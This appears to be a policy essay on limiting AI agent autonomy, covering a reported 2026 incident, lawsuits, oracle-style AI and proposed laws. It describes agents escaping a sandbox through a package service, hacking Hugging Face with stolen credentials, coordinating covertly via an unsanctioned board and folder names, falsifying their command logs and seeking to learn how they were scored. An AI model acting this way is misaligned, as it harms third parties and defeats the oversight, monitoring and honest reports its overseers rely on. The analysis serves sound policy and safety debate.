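In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The agents got out and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

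California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that the company knowingly developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards and is a "public nuisance" under state law. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta considers the attack "entirely foreseeable". He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he objects to. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified.

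In the two-developer game, the risk of a lawsuit adds to the expected cost of building agents by the size of the penalty multiplied by its probability. If the chance of a penalty is 5% each year, the penalty must be above 20 for its expected yearly cost to exceed 1. A penalty of 20 is five times the yearly payoff of a developer that is the only one with agents. A penalty on OpenAI alone would also do little to restrain its rivals unless they expected the same treatment.

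A developer that sold only answers could still be sued. Boone writes that at least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over its chatbot. The states say the chatbot has given dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to harm themselves or others. Lawsuits raise the cost of both answer-only systems and agents, and it isn't yet clear which will cost more.

OpenAI did slow down for a while, pausing some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for concern: the attack and early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. After a research model gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

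Most of the lasting changes concern containment and monitoring:

- In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, the company says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run.
- In October it announced that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training, as Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.
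- OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes sealed test environments, safeguards that block actions, and close monitoring. A central system can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

Cutting off the internet during training reduces the actions available to a model, but the model can still take hundreds of steps in a sealed environment without anyone approving them. OpenAI continued to sell agents rather than going back to selling only advice. It launched GPT-6 Astra in the same month as its second pause, and a more capable successor in November. Anthropic's agents had also attacked real systems during tests, and the company later released more capable ones. No leading developer appears to have stopped building autonomous systems because of these incidents.

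The pauses are also evidence against the strongest form of the race argument. OpenAI interrupted some of its most important work for a total of about 25 days and still shared the lead in November. In Gan's model, a company that halves the share of its computing power devoted to research still finishes in only 22.1 months instead of 18, because its stock of chips keeps growing. A developer can apparently accept some delay for safety and stay competitive, but it doesn't follow that it could stay competitive if it sold no agents for several years.

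### Whether a developer without agents could keep up

LawZero's Scientist AI is the most prominent attempt to build advanced AI without agency. By April 2026, LawZero had raised about $35 million from donors and hoped to reach hundreds of millions with government support, according to Wiblin. A frontier-scale model would cost billions.

Bengio argues that the Scientist AI method itself need not be more expensive. Developers could keep almost all of their data and techniques, changing mainly the training objective and the format of the data, and he thinks the result might be more capable. Wiblin doubted this, because companies would presumably be investing in the method if it were better. Bengio replied that companies didn't really understand it, since he had not yet published the mathematics. He has since published a theoretical safety case, but companies still have no performance measurements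 to compare with those of their own models.

Wiblin also pointed out that a leading company would take a big risk by moving, say, a fifth of its staff to Scientist AI. Suppose its position is worth 10. A failed attempt would lower this to 6, and a success, which has a 10% chance, would raise it to 15. The attempt is then worth

0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 15 = 6.9,

so the company should stay with its present method. A company far behind might have a position worth only 1, which a failure would lower to 0.6. For that company the attempt is worth

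0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 15 = 2.04,

about twice what it has now. Bengio found this reasoning plausible, but neither he nor Wiblin named a company that might try it.

Even a perfectly accurate oracle might sell badly at the frontier, because customers would still have to carry out its advice themselves. LawZero, Bengio's group, now plans an agent too. It is a non-profit without a finished product, so competitors can't have forced this decision. But it needs other people to adopt its design, and they want systems that act.

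An honest oracle could also encourage restraint by giving rivals a forecast they all trust. Suppose it estimated that the best available plan for controlling superintelligent AI had an 80% chance of failing. A developer who believed this would expect to gain much less from building such a system first, as in the game where the payoff of 4 falls to 2.5. But that developer would still need to trust its rivals to abstain. Some rivals might never ask the oracle, and others might build the system anyway, hoping to finish before someone more reckless.

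A developer without agents could also accept being a few years behind. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold. Together, these reduce the cost of training a model of fixed ability by a factor of about 4.5 each year. A model that costs $3 billion to train now would cost about $33 million in three years, which is roughly what LawZero had raised by April. This assumes that the improvements carry over to Scientist AI's unusual training, and that companies don't keep them secret.

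How much the delay matters depends on the product. Even in 2029, a biologist choosing among drug candidates could get a lot out of an honest oracle as capable as today's best models. But the guardrail that LawZero wants to sell first has to be at least as capable as the agents it checks, and by 2029 those agents would be three years ahead of it. Bengio asks developers not to let untrusted AI design the next generation of AI. If LawZero follows this advice and its rivals don't, it will go without much of the AI help that METR found was speeding up Anthropic's research, and the gap may be longer than three years.

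## Rules and agreements that would limit autonomy

A premise of the race argument is that no binding agreement stops developers from building agents. By late 2026, legislators, governments and the developers themselves had proposed several limits that might do so. A rule could limit a system's capability, its access to tools and networks, the time it may work without human approval, or its goal-directedness. A limit on capability would apply equally to an agent and an oracle running the same model, while the other limits could leave the oracle unaffected. Any rule also has to account for how easily a customer can turn an answering system into an agent by running it in a loop.

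### What an inspector could check

Rules usually target capability, which developers mostly measure with benchmarks. Enforcing a cap requires proof that a model can't do more than the cap allows. A good benchmark score proves only that a model can do something, and a perfect score shows only that the test was too easy. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* notes that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI justify releasing models partly by upper bounds on risk, and suggests testing models on unsolved problems instead. Those may not last long either, now that AI is proving famous conjectures. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly objects that the evaluations and audits in OpenAI's plan for federal regulation rely on methods that nobody has yet developed.

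Testing the model alone also does not measure what a loop adds. As with GPT-4 Turbo on software faults, a model could score below a ceiling by itself and exceed it once a customer wrote the loop.

Access is easier to check, because an inspector can sit at a supposedly isolated machine and try to reach the internet. Isolation usually fails because of exceptions. According to Lu and Bengio, the test machines in the Hugging Face incident could still use Artifactory, a service for installing software packages, which had limited internet access. The agents got out through it and also used it to leave notes for agents in other tests. When OpenAI rebuilt the service, the agents wrote messages in folder names.

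Even modest access can let an agent do harm. In a test by Britain's AI Security Institute that deliberately allowed internet access, an agent submitted malicious code to a real public software project and invented online identities to vouch for it. This mainly required creating accounts and posting text.

A limit on how long an agent can act without approval needs a reliable record. European lorry drivers must take a 45-minute break after four and a half hours of driving, and a sealed device in the cab records whether they do. An agent's log could serve the same purpose if the agent can't falsify it. In the Hugging Face incident, agents found ways to make their records show one command when they had run another, and about 7% of the agents investigators examined had tried this on a small scale. Lu and Bengio suggest a separate monitor that receives a copy of every action through a one-way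 channel, so the agent can't write to it.

Counting human approvals isn't enough to limit an agent's autonomy, since a person who approves 400 steps in an hour has an average of nine seconds for each. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) instead grades agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or, at the highest level of autonomy, observer.

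A company that sells only answers would also have to detect when a program is asking the questions. It could limit how fast it answers each account. At one answer a minute, most people would hardly notice the delay, but a loop of 20,000 steps would take about two weeks. Customers could avoid the limit by rotating among many accounts, and anyone who can download the model can run it without the limit.

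Goal-directedness has no agreed measure, so an inspector could more easily check how a company trained its model, for example whether any training signal came from the results of the model's actions. A ban on such signals would make Bengio's consequence-invariant training a legal requirement, and it would prohibit much of the reinforcement learning used to train today's leading models. A customer could still give the resulting predictor a goal by writing one into its prompt and running it in a loop.

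### A dial for agency

Boddy and Joseph want regulators to measure agency inside the model. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers while it works. Boddy and Joseph would train a simple formula, called a linear probe, to estimate from these numbers how rigid, independent or persistent the model currently is. Software would then adjust the numbers until the estimate matched a target between −1 and 1.

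Suppose the list contains only two numbers, 2 and 1, and the probe for persistence multiplies them by 0.6 and 0.8. The score is

0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.

To bring the score down to 0.5, the software subtracts 1.5 × 0.6 from the first number and 1.5 × 0.8 from the second, leaving 1.1 and −0.2. Earlier researchers used the same technique to build a dashboard where people could see and change a chatbot's assumptions about their age, gender and education.

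With a standard scale of agency, regulators could test agents before release, as they crash-test cars, and set different limits for different industries. Insurers could charge more for high-agency systems in sensitive work. Governments could also agree on a ceiling that no system may exceed. For critical infrastructure, Boddy and Joseph suggest low rigidity and independence but high persistence, to make systems reliable. This is debatable, because a persistent system is also more likely to work around someone who tries to stop it.

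The main objection is that a scaffold can supply the agency that the dial removes. Suppose a model with low persistence gives up after one attempt, which succeeds 30% of the time. If a scaffold restarts it ten times and the attempts are independent, the probability of success is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97,

and the dial still reads low. Whoever runs the model could also turn the dial back up.

### Tool AI as a policy

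Anthony Aguirre (2023) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that nobody should yet be allowed to build AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on AI risk. He calls the controllable alternatives "Tool AI", using the term more broadly than Karnofsky does. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he allows a bot that bids in auctions by itself but can do nothing else. He also allows smart, general oracles that stay passive, though systems with two of the three properties would need careful management.

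Aguirre wants developers of permitted systems that act by themselves to guarantee the limits of what those systems can do. The guarantee should include a probability of failure and a justification for that number, as in other dangerous industries. He hopes developers will eventually be able to prove mathematically that, for instance, a person can always shut a program down.

Aguirre thinks people would give up surprisingly little under such limits. He argues that physicists, for example, need better tools more than they need replacements. Some cures would arrive later, which he counts as a real loss. But if superintelligence offers benefits that tools can't, people can still have them once somebody knows how to build it safely.

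Keep The Future Human proposes enforcing the policy by tracking and capping computing power, and by making developers of highly autonomous, general and capable systems strictly liable for harm. Aguirre would cap the training of a model at 10²⁷ operations. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would need about 290 days to reach that cap. Few companies could exceed it, and they would struggle to hide the data centres.

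However, the cap would loosen as algorithms improve. If they cut the computation needed for a given result threefold each year, after three years the same cap would allow a model that once required 27 times as much computation. A more basic objection is that a smart, general oracle already has two of the three properties, and a customer can add the third, autonomy, by running it in a loop. Part of Aguirre's answer is to restrict the public release of powerful models, because users can strip out their safety measures. This would help only if the companies that host the models also watched for loops.

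### A line at full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues grade systems by how far the model determines what a program does. They were researchers at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked the following year. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on the program's course. At higher levels, the model picks between branches, chooses which functions to run and decides whether to continue. At the top level, it writes and runs new code. The researchers argue that the risk to people rises as users hand over more control, and they oppose building systems at the top level.

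In 1980, American computers falsely reported a huge Soviet missile attack, and people discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems. This false alarm is a good argument for requiring human approval of irreversible actions, but a weaker argument against autonomy in work that someone can throw away.

The grading is also a poor measure of danger. A system that writes and runs code on a sealed machine to prove a theorem is at the top level, while one that only chooses among ten existing functions ranks lower, even if one of those functions transfers money. Coding agents write and run new code, so a literal ban would remove one of the industry's best-selling products. If the rule exempted agents that work within limits set by people, inspectors would have to judge those limits, which would again mostly mean checking what the agents can access.

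### Laws and bills in late 2026

Most governments have chosen other limits. The EU's AI Act is already law, though some of its duties don't apply yet. The American measures in the table are still proposals, and the Manchester Compact is a British plan for international negotiations.

| Measure | Where it draws its line | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Capability | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
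| FRONTIER Act | Capability | Evaluations, without binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Capability, and human oversight of AI development | Government testing and safety standards |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Capability, and "precursor" traits | A permanent ban on superintelligence |
| EU AI Act | A system's use, and the computing power behind a model | Human oversight of high-risk uses |
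| Manchester Compact | Human control | Principles for countries to negotiate |

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a release carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing system. A licence would cover a model's release, so the same approval could allow either a chat window or an agent that runs all night.

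They consider the SAFE AI Act stronger. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues interpret this as allowing CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

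That power concerns how companies build AI, so it wouldn't directly restrict a customer's agent. Another part of the draft would, by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, such as cancelling a stranger's gym reservation. In the two-developer game, both developers stop building agents if each must pay for all the harm it causes. A pure oracle takes no such actions, so the liability rule would give developers a financial reason to prefer one.

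Most of the SAFE draft would take effect after 18 months, although the power to halt a model in an emergency would apply almost immediately. At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, 18 months of progress would equal roughly three years at the old pace.

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a narrower bill, would let federal evaluators ask companies how much of their AI development happens without human review, according to the Office of Representative Whitesides. Anthropic's draft law would instead restrict models based on the harm they could cause. *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the government could block a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. This rule could cover an oracle that explained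 how to make a biological weapon, but it would not cover an agent that deleted a small firm's records.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, as Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Because superintelligence is a level of capability, the ban would cover a superintelligent oracle too, unless Congress made an exception. The bill would also prohibit systems with listed "precursor" traits. Such a list can separate agents from oracles if it names ways of acting, but the magazine *Reason* objected in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. Casar has since given priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

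The EU's AI Act contains the most explicit duty of human oversight. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard their output and stop them. But whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use, so an oracle that only ranks job applicants is high-risk, while an agent that edits software all night usually isn't. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as *The National Law Review* reported.

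For general-purpose models, the EU AI Act presumes a systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Autonomy and access to tools are only among the other criteria the European Commission may consider when it classifies a model.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed on 30 November that nations agree to always keep humans in control of AI. Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency of the G20, covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Of the measures in the table, this comes closest to making limits on autonomy the priority. It doesn't yet specify which actions need approval, and a government could sign it while its companies sold agents that run for days.

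### The developers' own limits

On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits would rise over time, and that developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before each increase. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He has a point if developers judge their own safeguards, but an outside judge with the power to refuse an increase would make the limits real.

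OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which is

e^(average of −ln p),

where −ln p is the penalty used in text-prediction training. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction. The measure is cheap to compute and doesn't run out of hard questions as quickly as an examination does.

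Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The history of Go supports the first objection. A limit on how accurately a network could predict professionals' moves would have restrained the network trained on human games before it restrained AlphaGo Zero, which was stronger.

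This measure is also awkward for comparing models with people. Redwood Research found in 2022 that even fairly small language models predicted the next token better than people did, years before models could do a day's work by themselves.

Kaplan's last objection is the most serious for anyone who hopes to keep AI as an oracle. A cap on perplexity would restrain a company that made its model a better predictor, but it would let a rival train a model of the same perplexity to act as an agent. Scientist AI, which is meant to gain its abilities through prediction, might reach the cap first.

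### Which limits could be enforced

Governments could most easily enforce limits on autonomy at the largest developers, because there are few of them, they need enormous data centres, and evaluators working on site could inspect network connections, training code and records of human approval. The White House has already given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. Auditors could check compliance with some rules without first defining goal-directedness, such as a rule that a person must approve every change to a frontier training run.

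Outside the laboratories, a rule would be more practical if it applied where an action takes effect. A bank can require a person to confirm every large transfer, whichever model prepared it. European banks must already ask for two independent proofs of identity for many online payments, though an agent that controls its owner's phone might supply both. The gym's booking system could have protected its customers just by checking who was cancelling. Such rules apply equally to an agent, a simple script and a human thief, so they don't depend on recognising a loop. They are much less useful against persuasion or an agent that only needs to post text on a public website.

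A national rule would not bind foreign competitors. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that American limits on capability would also slow Chinese developers, because they would have weaker American models to copy and fewer methods to steal. This is plausible for companies that follow the leaders closely, but the limits wouldn't stop one that had caught up. The argument is also weaker for limits on autonomy. If American companies kept improving their models but sold only answers, a foreign company that copied or stole a model could run it in a loop as an agent.

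Rules that limit access or require approval would still allow useful oracles. A biologist could ask which of ten thousand compounds to test, and a mathematician could run a long proof search on a sealed machine. A ban on rewarding results would also allow question-answering systems, though nobody knows how good they would be. Capability limits would allow oracles only below the threshold, where agents would be legal too. Among the American proposals, the liability rule in the SAFE draft gives developers the clearest reason to sell systems that advise rather than act.
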